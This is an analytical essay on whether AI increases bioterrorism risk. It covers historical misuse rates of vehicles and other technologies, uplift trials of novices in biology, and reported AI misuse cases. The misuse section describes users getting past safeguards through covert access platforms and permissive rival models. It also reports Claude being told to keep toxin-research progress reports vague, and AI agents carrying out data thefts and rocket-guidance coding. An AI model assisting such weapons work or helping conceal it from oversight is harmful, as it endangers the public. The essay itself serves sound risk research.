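Almost any adult in a rich country can get a car, so vehicle attacks show how often people try to kill strangers when hardly any skill is necessary. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 324 attacks as of July 2025, excluding attacks on people the driver knew, on officials and on other vehicles. The earliest attack it records took place in 1964, 56 years after Ford began selling the Model T.

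About 270 of these attacks have happened since the start of 2013, killing 480 people and injuring 2,757. That is 21 attacks a year, compared with about one a year between 1964 and 2012. Researchers probably missed many of the older cases, but it is hard to believe they missed 19 out of every 20.

The United States had 85 of the recent attacks and has about 250 million adults, which gives a rate of 0.027 per million person-years, almost the same as the 0.03 in Righetti's model. If both numbers were right, a science graduate would be about as likely to start a month-long project to cause an epidemic in a given year as an American adult is to drive into a crowd. The comparison is not exact, because the vehicle count leaves out people who planned an attack and gave up, but it is still a good reason to think the model's rate is too high.

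Fears about vehicle attacks were partly justified. According to Jenkins and Butterworth, jihadists had been urging their followers to use vehicles since 2010. The deadliest attack, in Nice, came six years later and accounts for 18% of all deaths from vehicle attacks since 2013. But vehicles have not become terrorists' usual weapon. They were used in six of the 366 terrorist incidents in the American tally cited by Global Security Review.

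### Drones, printed guns and radioactive sources

Cheap camera drones became popular with hobbyists around 2013, and armed groups soon turned them into weapons. In October 2016, an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. Armies have since used huge numbers of small drones in Ukraine. Armies, militias and criminal gangs, rather than individuals acting alone, carried out the best-known deadly drone attacks up to 2025.

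An American activist published plans for a working 3D-printed pistol in May 2013, and many people feared that untraceable weapons would become widespread. In 2019, a gunman in Halle, Germany, killed two people after building several weapons himself, some with printed parts. In December 2024, someone shot dead a health insurance executive in New York with a pistol that police believed was partly printed. Printed guns have contributed to a few killings, but attackers still overwhelmingly use factory-made ones.

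Hospitals and researchers in the United States have been able to buy reactor-made radioactive materials since 1946. Someone used a radioactive source to murder a businessman in Moscow in 1993. Governments became much more worried about dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, after September 2001. No one is known to have set one off. None of the 366 American incidents was radiological.

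| Technology | Available from | First deadly misuse by an individual | Frequency since | Were early fears right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger jets flown by suicidal pilots | 1952 | 1982 | 6 cases by 2015, 3 of them only probable | Security focused on hijackers, but pilots were a danger too |
| Vehicles driven into crowds | 1908 | 1964 (earliest known attack) | 324 attacks by July 2025 | Partly; a wave came, then eased |
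| Small drones | About 2013 | No well-known case up to 2025 | Deaths mostly caused by armies and armed groups | Yes for armed groups, not so far for individuals |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | 2019 or 2024, depending on how much of the gun must be printed | A few killings | Mostly not so far |
| Radioactive sources | 1946 | 1993 | Isolated murders, no known dirty bomb | Not so far |

These five technologies are not a random sample, because people remember technologies that somebody misused or that experts loudly warned about and forget the thousands that caused neither harm nor alarm. The table is therefore better evidence about how misuse develops than about how likely people are to misuse a new technology.

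### Why the first case can take decades

A long delay before the first misuse can mean that few people have the technology and very few of them want to kill with it. If each of N people commits attacks at a rate of r per year, the average wait for the first attack is 1/(r × N) years. With 100,000 airline pilots and 0.33 attacks per million pilots per year, the average wait would be 30 years. The gap between the first passenger jets and the 1982 crash was also 30 years, so the danger could have been constant throughout that time.

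Cars are harder to explain in this way. At today's American rate, 100 million adults would carry out nearly three vehicle attacks a year, yet the earliest known case came 56 years after the Model T. Some early attacks are probably missing from the record. But it also seems likely that few people thought of using a car as a weapon until others had done it, which would mean that the rate of intent is not fixed by human nature.

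An idea can also circulate for years before anyone carries it out. Jenkins and Butterworth recount that in November 1972, three men hijacked an American airliner and threatened to crash it into a nuclear facility in Tennessee. According to Global Security Review, a security simulation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing raised the possibility that terrorists would use airliners as missiles. In 2000, a sceptic could have said that nothing had come of the idea in 28 years, but hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon the following year.

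A warning that has not come true may be wrong or only early, and the two cases look the same. Eighty years without a dirty bomb are fairly good evidence that few people both want one and can make it. The lack of a well-known killing by a lone drone operator is much weaker evidence about drones, because it covers only about a dozen years.

### Imitation

Misuse often comes in waves after a publicised case. Jenkins and Butterworth counted 28 airline hijackings worldwide in 1968, 84 in 1969, and 77, 56 and 58 in the next three years. None of the 225 hijackers of 1968 and 1969 died, and many received asylum or a quick release, but 21 of the 120 hijackers in 1972 died. The United States began screening every passenger in January 1973, and hijackings fell steeply.

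Vehicle attacks also come in clusters, but they have not multiplied as hijackings did. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that the greater risk to the attacker may explain the difference. About 27% of vehicle attackers died, compared with their figure of roughly 10% for hijackers between 1968 and 1972. That 10% is too high, because they divided 30 deaths by 303 hijackings. There were 605 hijackers, so about 5% of them died.

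After the Nice attack, imitators killed 12 people and wounded 67 that autumn, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026). One attack on a Berlin Christmas market killed 12, so the other imitators apparently killed nobody. The title of Jenkins and Butterworth's *Vehicle Ramming Attacks Fall in 2019* indicates that the number of attacks later declined.

Another surge began in November 2024, with 27 attacks in nine months. At the average rate since 2013, there would have been about 16, and the chance of 27 or more would be roughly 1%. That 1% figure somewhat overstates the evidence for imitation, because the researchers chose those nine months after noticing that they had unusually many attacks.

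There is less evidence about pilots. Kenedi describes a pilot who flew out over the water two weeks after the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, when the media were speculating about a deliberate crash. One case could easily be a coincidence. Kenedi also cites research which found that road deaths, which are far more numerous, rose by 9% in the week after a publicised suicide.

An epidemic attack would be harder to imitate than a vehicle attack. Someone who saw news of the truck attack in Nice could find a truck the same week, whereas someone inspired by an epidemic would need months of work and skills that most people lack. Many people might also believe the outbreak was natural, and so not think of copying it. But if AI reduced the time and skill required, imitation would become easier, and a rate of intent estimated from decades with few attacks would then be too low.

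### When the harm has no ceiling

One objection is that experience with trucks and airliners is falsely reassuring, because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker is dead, whereas a truck eventually stops and an airliner holds a few hundred people. Righetti assumes that a release that grew into an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average (range 100,000 to 10 million). Vehicle attacks have killed about 38 people a year since 2013, which is the same yearly average as one epidemic of that average size every 66,000 years.

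The objection is correct about damage, but misuse rates from other technologies are used here to estimate how often people try. The potential damage affects that only by changing who wants to try. An epidemic that could spread without limit might attract the few people who want to kill as many as possible, and deter the much larger number who have a particular target or want to spare their own side.

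Pilot suicides provide some evidence that the second effect is stronger. Kenedi found 78 pilots who used an aircraft to kill themselves, or tried to, and only 13 of them killed other people or seemed to intend it. In the six airliner cases, everyone who died was on board, which Kenedi had not expected. Even people prepared to kill more than a hundred strangers apparently made no effort to kill more. There are only six cases, and Kenedi excluded terrorism, but they fit Righetti's guess that wanting to cause an epidemic is at least ten times rarer than wanting to crash an airliner.

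Apparent limits on the harm a technology can do can also be wrong. Before September 2001, the worst a hijacker seemed able to do was kill everyone on board. Most of the people killed in the September 11 attacks were on the ground, although the attackers belonged to an organisation rather than acting alone.

The lack of a ceiling matters most for how long a government can safely wait before acting. The United States began screening every airline passenger only after hijackers had seized 303 aircraft worldwide in five years. Learning from attacks was tolerable because each one did limited damage. The vehicle attacks since 2013 and the six airliner crashes together killed 1,052 people, while a single epidemic at the low end of Righetti's range would kill about 95 times as many.

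## Experiments on whether AI helps novices in biology

Researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps people with biological tasks by testing volunteers, because waiting for evidence from real epidemic attacks would be too dangerous. They usually give everyone the same task, let half use AI models as well as the internet, let the rest use only the internet, and compare the results. In most of these experiments, participants only write plans or answer questions. A few experiments have had novices do real laboratory work, and AI has so far helped much less with that.

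### Written plans, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked small teams to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams could use one of two chatbots, and others had only the internet. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans made with AI had such serious flaws that they would almost certainly have failed. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave some of them a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. With the model, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

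These results reassured people because RAND and OpenAI found little difference between what a chatbot could supply and what a search engine could. Earlier demonstrations, such as the recipe that Casagrande took to the White House briefing, had shown only what a chatbot could supply.

But RAND's teams used public models, whose refusals hindered them. In OpenAI's experiment, the average differences all favoured the participants with AI, and a hundred people divided into four groups were too few to detect a small benefit.

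Later planning studies, with better models, got different results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude 4 models with the safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers a narrower task, in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with AI.

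Experts seem to benefit as well. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs averaged 64% of the available marks for their plans with the model and 37% with only the internet, although the graders judged no plan fully viable. The 2024 studies are therefore out of date as evidence that AI is no better than a search engine for planning.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

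A good plan is useful only to someone who can carry it out, so researchers have also tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work. The early pilots had ten participants or fewer. In 2024, Anthropic ran one with eight people and saw no benefit from AI, though everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Both pilots were too small to give a clear answer.

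Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

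Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was a warm-up in measuring liquids. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that cannot copy itself, and the fifth task was measuring genetic material. The staff taught laboratory safety but no biology, so participants had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

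The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested how useful the models were, not how well AI companies restrict them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, partly funded the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

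Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The bottom row shows the result that the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important. In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group (P = 0.759). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks, although growing cells came close (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users and 63% of the others succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference.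 AI users also finished that task about six days sooner.

AI users did better on the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of more than two and a half times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

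### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine in the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The result therefore gives no sign of a benefit, but it is also weak evidence that there was none. Even if ten AI users had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant, since that would have required 13.

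The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

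Sceptics can fairly reply that a dramatic effect would have been obvious. If 40% of the AI group had finished, 31 people would have done so, but four did. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial, wrote for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems right. The trial is strong evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it provides very little evidence about whether they doubled the small number who could finish.

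Five people in the internet group, all with almost no experience, completed the core tasks in at most 156 hours, about four working weeks, without AI or a teacher. More than half of the group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. These results weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, regardless of whether AI helps novices. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and warns against treating inexperience as a security strategy. However, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately, without having to join them into a single project. The stand-in virus is also simpler to make than some dangerous ones.

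### A much larger effect on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger benefit. Novices worked through eight sets of difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Those who used AI models of the same generation as Active Site's were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

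The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while expert virologists scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

Some of these results are less impressive than they sound. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and another 47 did the programming tasks. Some participants had experience evaluating AI models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Their scores show how hard the questions were, but they don't show that a novice with a chatbot could replace an expert at work.

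The novices' scores in the study probably understate what the models knew. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% on their own, while novices who used them scored 25%. People presumably asked poor questions or rejected correct answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. About 90% of AI users gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. That is worrying, although the figure would include anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it.

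### How both results can be true

Novices' clumsiness cannot fully explain why AI helped them less with laboratory work than with finding correct answers. If clumsiness ruined nine out of every ten attempts in both groups, success would be ten times rarer for everyone, but a group with three and a half times as many correct plans would still have three and a half times as many successes. Something must also have made AI's advantage in knowledge smaller in the laboratory.

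One likely reason is that the internet group had better information in the Active Site trial. Specialists wrote many of the written test questions to be hard to answer with a search engine, and people with a search engine scored about 5%, whereas the trial's laboratory tasks used standard techniques that many websites and videos explain. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks fits this explanation. When they gave all the participants in a long virology problem the key scientific paper, the advantage of AI disappeared, with scores of 58% without AI and 53% with it. This result is only suggestive, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

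People doing laboratory work also get feedback that people taking a test may never get. If their cells die, they know that something went wrong and can try again the next day. Over eight weeks, people without AI could correct many of the mistakes that AI might have helped them avoid.

Hong and colleagues also found that the AI models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that models released up to October 2025 similarly struggled to design DNA constructs from start to finish.

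In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the trial's chat transcripts. They conclude that the models often gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. They also show that AI advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026: a newer model chose the right materials and method where an older one chose wrongly. This improvement is the best reason to doubt that the trial's result still holds, because better models can remove errors caused by bad advice, though not those caused by poor manual skill.

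The way participants used AI may also have affected their results. Two in five AI users never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model to find the problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. By contrast, the UK institute reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. Neither result shows much about whether using AI more helps, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work, while people who are struggling may also ask more questions.

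### Newer trials and stronger models

The UK AI Security Institute says novices in its laboratory studies can succeed at hard tasks with access to an AI model. It has not published the number of participants or the success rate of a comparison group, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed. The institute also cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

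Reflection AI, an American company, ran a newer trial of its Beam model before making it free to download. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 people without a scientific education who had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model that is also free to download. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

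Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The many zeros suggest that five hours with a good model is not enough for most people with no scientific background. But the trial compared one AI model with another and had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift as this field usually defines it. Even the comparison between models depends mostly on one person. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

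As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial as large as Active Site's using models from 2026. The delay is partly due to how long such trials take. Active Site needed a team of four for more than a year, and according to Righetti, companies released four new frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. He proposes running such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for an industry that spends billions on training models, and he considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost.

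Current models are much stronger than the ones in the trial. Reflection tested 13 freely downloadable models on laboratory questions about human pathogens, and they scored between 48% and 61%. The reference score for human experts is 31%. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41% on an earlier version of the same test. The best commercial models are generally ahead of the downloadable ones, so these scores probably understate what the best available models can do.

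Some newer tests are closer to practical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures whether AI agents, which can use software and complete many steps without help, can do computer-based tasks such as designing DNA and programming laboratory equipment. The leading models match or exceed human experts. In a physical test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA. Active Site's participants also had access to o4-mini, but most failed to assemble DNA by hand. The two tasks were not identical, but the results suggest that a model may be more useful to someone with a suitable robot than to someone working by hand.

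OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests models on 100 routine tasks that require interpreting raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that tidy test questions leave out. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI reports that models still fall short in some areas. Given all this evidence, a repeat of the Active Site trial today would likely find a larger benefit. It is hard to predict how much larger, because experts who relied on test scores overestimated the effect last time.

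A repeat might also recruit people with more training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all their participants had very little. Trained biologists are much closer to being able to do dangerous work, but there seems to be no published trial of whether AI helps them in a physical laboratory.

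### What trials cannot measure

An uplift measured in a trial is not the same as an increase in risk, because a trial of volunteers paid by the hour to grow harmless cells does not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic. In a survey that accompanied the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

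The trial also took place in the open. Participants did not have to build a laboratory, buy supplies without arousing suspicion or hide their work from the people they lived with. A lone actor would have to do all of this without a safety officer nearby. AI might help with these problems, or it might lead an overconfident person into mistakes that attract attention. Experiments in a licensed laboratory cannot show which.

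The trial also did not test whether novices would persist on their own. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Righetti's earlier report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that only about a third of would-be attackers who work on a biological weapon for one month would continue to three. In this respect, the trial probably overstates how capable novices would be alone. But it stopped after eight weeks and did not let participants study at home, whereas a determined person could work for a year. Nobody has tested whether the benefit of AI would grow over that time or shrink as people without it caught up.

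Trials are good at estimating AI's effect on the average participant, but the danger may come from a few unusually gifted novices, and the effect on them is the hardest to measure. Suppose AI enabled one novice in 1,000 to complete a project they could not have completed otherwise, and made no difference to anyone else. A group of 77 would have a 93% chance of containing no such person, in which case the trial would find no effect. Yet among a million novices with access to the same AI, 1,000 would gain a new and dangerous ability.

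The Kimi user who scored 56 might be someone of this kind, might have been lucky, or might have done just as well with a search engine. Running the same trial with more people would be an expensive way to find out. If one novice in 1,000 is of this kind, the rule of three implies that the AI group would need about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. That would cost about $37 million at Active Site's average cost per participant, although a larger trial should cost less per person. It would be cheaper to recruit people who have already shown unusual talent for teaching themselves difficult practical skills, and test whether AI helps them.

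## Known cases of AI misuse since chatbots became public

Trials cannot show what people choose to do with AI, because researchers set the volunteers' tasks. Evidence of what people choose comes from AI companies' records, criminal cases and intelligence agencies. It covers bombings, large data thefts and some worrying virology, but there is no publicly known case of an amateur using AI to make a pathogen.

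### Five biological cases

Most of the public evidence on biological misuse comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five biological cases without naming the institutions or countries involved.

The first began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to give a mosquito-borne virus new or stronger properties, which is known as gain-of-function research. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

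That same month, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company judged that these models had provided mainly clerical help. In the third case, someone used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application was for a state-linked laboratory and concerned how the family of viruses that includes smallpox suppresses the immune system.

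In one of the last two cases, a researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that paralyse. In the other, a researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in the programme's quarterly progress reports.

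Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also shared its findings with governments and other AI companies, and worked with partners to take down the networks that had provided access. The platform's operator was back within days. Requests that Claude would have refused went to a competitor's more permissive model, and the virus research continued despite the bans, with Claude helping to edit the results.

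Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The same experiments can contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists may not know which purpose their work serves. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic's report. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that users do not announce such plans "in a comic book kind of way".

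The users' secrecy is weak evidence of bad intentions, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide to use it for anything, including a search for a cure. Suppose 1% of such users work on weapons and all of them hide, while 90% of the others hide too. Learning that a user is hiding then raises the chance of weapons work from 1% to only 1.1%. The request for vague progress reports is more suspicious, because users don't need vague reports to get around a regional ban. But scientists may also be vague about unpublished or defensive work.

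All five cases involve working scientists with training and equipment that an amateur at home would lack, and several had state support or access to specialised laboratories. The cases are therefore evidence of how AI might speed up research that a state could turn into weapons, whereas the sceptical argument is about individuals who could not do the work without AI. The cases support Hersman and Nelson's complaint that AI companies think too much about lone attackers and too little about states.

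The cases Anthropic chose are not good evidence that amateurs have stopped trying, or never started. It picked notable and novel cases instead of typical ones, and a novice who gave up when a filter blocked the first question would not be notable or novel. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but that kind of search can only find people with institutions behind them. A count of untrained people who asked for help with a weapon, and a record of how far they got, would be better evidence about the threat from individuals.

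### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On New Year's Day 2025, an American special forces soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck, which exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said that the chatbot had given him publicly available information along with warnings. Given his military training, ChatGPT probably helped him little more than a search engine would have.

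That May, Guy Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They charged another man, Daniel Park, with shipping him chemicals for the bomb. Park died in custody before trial, so no court examined how much the chatbot had contributed. But people were building car bombs long before chatbots existed, and the chemicals seem to have helped Bartkus more than the chatbot did.

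Some people who want mass death are anti-natalists, as Bartkus was, so his case is unusually relevant to biological weapons. He had access to a chatbot and was willing to use violence, yet he chose a car bomb. His choice is what we would expect from the substitution argument, though it is only one case.

Poisonings are somewhat closer to biological attacks. In early 2026, police in Seoul accused a woman of murdering two men with drugged drinks, and said she had asked ChatGPT how dangerous the drugs were. Ordinary medicine leaflets carry similar warnings, so the chatbot's answers matter mainly as evidence of what she knew. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor they accused of preparing ricin for a terrorist attack. Even if he consulted a chatbot, his case would be weak evidence of uplift, because he had medical training and people without any had made ricin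 before.

GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, is concerned that chatbots can help people who want to use a toxin develop a feasible plot faster. It also cites UN and EU work on the remaining hurdles, including the need for specialised expertise, controlled substances and suitable facilities. The concern is plausible, and it is easier to check than a prediction about epidemics because toxin plots are common enough that a large increase would be noticeable within a few years.

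Chatbots may also influence what people want to do. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which had encouraged him. The attack required little expertise, so any effect the chatbot had was on his resolve. Uplift trials are not designed to measure encouragement, but it could matter in a long biological project that most people would abandon.

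Investigators will find chatbots in more attackers' histories simply because more people use them, just as they now find search engines and mobile phones. Better evidence that AI made a difference would be attackers succeeding at things that similar people used to fail at, and that did not happen in any of these cases.

### Why hacking came first

Some hackers do seem to pass that test. According to Anthropic, AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between individuals and state-sponsored hacking teams. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

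One set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another attack, the hackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic picked striking examples, and its claim about how many people such campaigns used to require is a judgement rather than a measurement. ShinyHunters was also stealing data on a large scale before it had these tools. But attacks on real organisations are stronger evidence than test scores, and these were far from isolated. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of an earlier study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that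 Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them had used AI to write malware.

Misuse appeared in hacking first, probably mainly because the AI's output can itself be the weapon. A program works as soon as someone runs it, while a laboratory protocol still requires a laboratory, materials and manual skill. Hackers can also make many more attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working against any one company would succeed ten times, on average, if tried on 1,000 companies. Someone with a 1% chance of completing a month-long laboratory project would have only an 11% chance of succeeding even once in a year of trying.

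Hacking can also be profitable. Criminals can sell stolen data or demand a ransom for it, often from another country and without physical danger, so many people were already doing it when AI arrived. Hardly anyone can profit from an epidemic. Part of the contrast may also reflect which cases get recorded, because a company that receives a ransom demand knows it has been attacked, whereas a failed experiment in a garage may go unnoticed.

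The same report's section on conventional weapons describes a group in northern Yemen that used several instances of Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. New rockets often fail even when human engineers write the software, so one failure is weak evidence about the code. The case falls between hacking and biology because the group still needed hardware, expertise and a physical test, however quickly it could write software.

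The hacking cases weaken two of the sceptics' arguments: that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find, and that individuals cannot acquire the abilities of a team. Ouagrham-Gormley bases the second argument on the knowledge that team members hold collectively. In hacking, AI agents can now do much of the work that used to require teammates. How far this will extend to biology depends largely on how much biological work moves onto computers and into automated laboratories.

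### Warnings from MI5 and MI6

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, discussed AI in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), his greatest concern about its misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) describes a related warning that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, gave in Doha on 5 December. Both chiefs combined what their agencies had seen with what they feared.

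| Statement | Agency | Observed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers have used AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods | MI5 | Observed |
| AI is already strengthening some threats, especially cyberattacks | MI5 | Observed |
| People are using AI to accelerate conflict and spread mistrust | MI6 | Observed |
| Terrorists could use AI to develop biological weapons or new pathogens | MI5 | Predicted |
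| Less sophisticated attackers may become more capable if governments fail to set effective guardrails | MI5 | Predicted, with a condition |
| Rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons | MI6 | Predicted |
| The world faces a period of broad cyber disruption | MI6 | Predicted |

McCallum also said that AI's potential to help make destructive biological weapons had not yet become reality, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). His statement supports the sceptics' premise better than a lack of press reports does, because MI5 knows about plots that never become public. MI5 has also just opened a centre to study AI threats, so it would have some reason to mention a real case if it had one. But it might keep quiet about a live investigation, and it could easily be unaware of a plot in another country.

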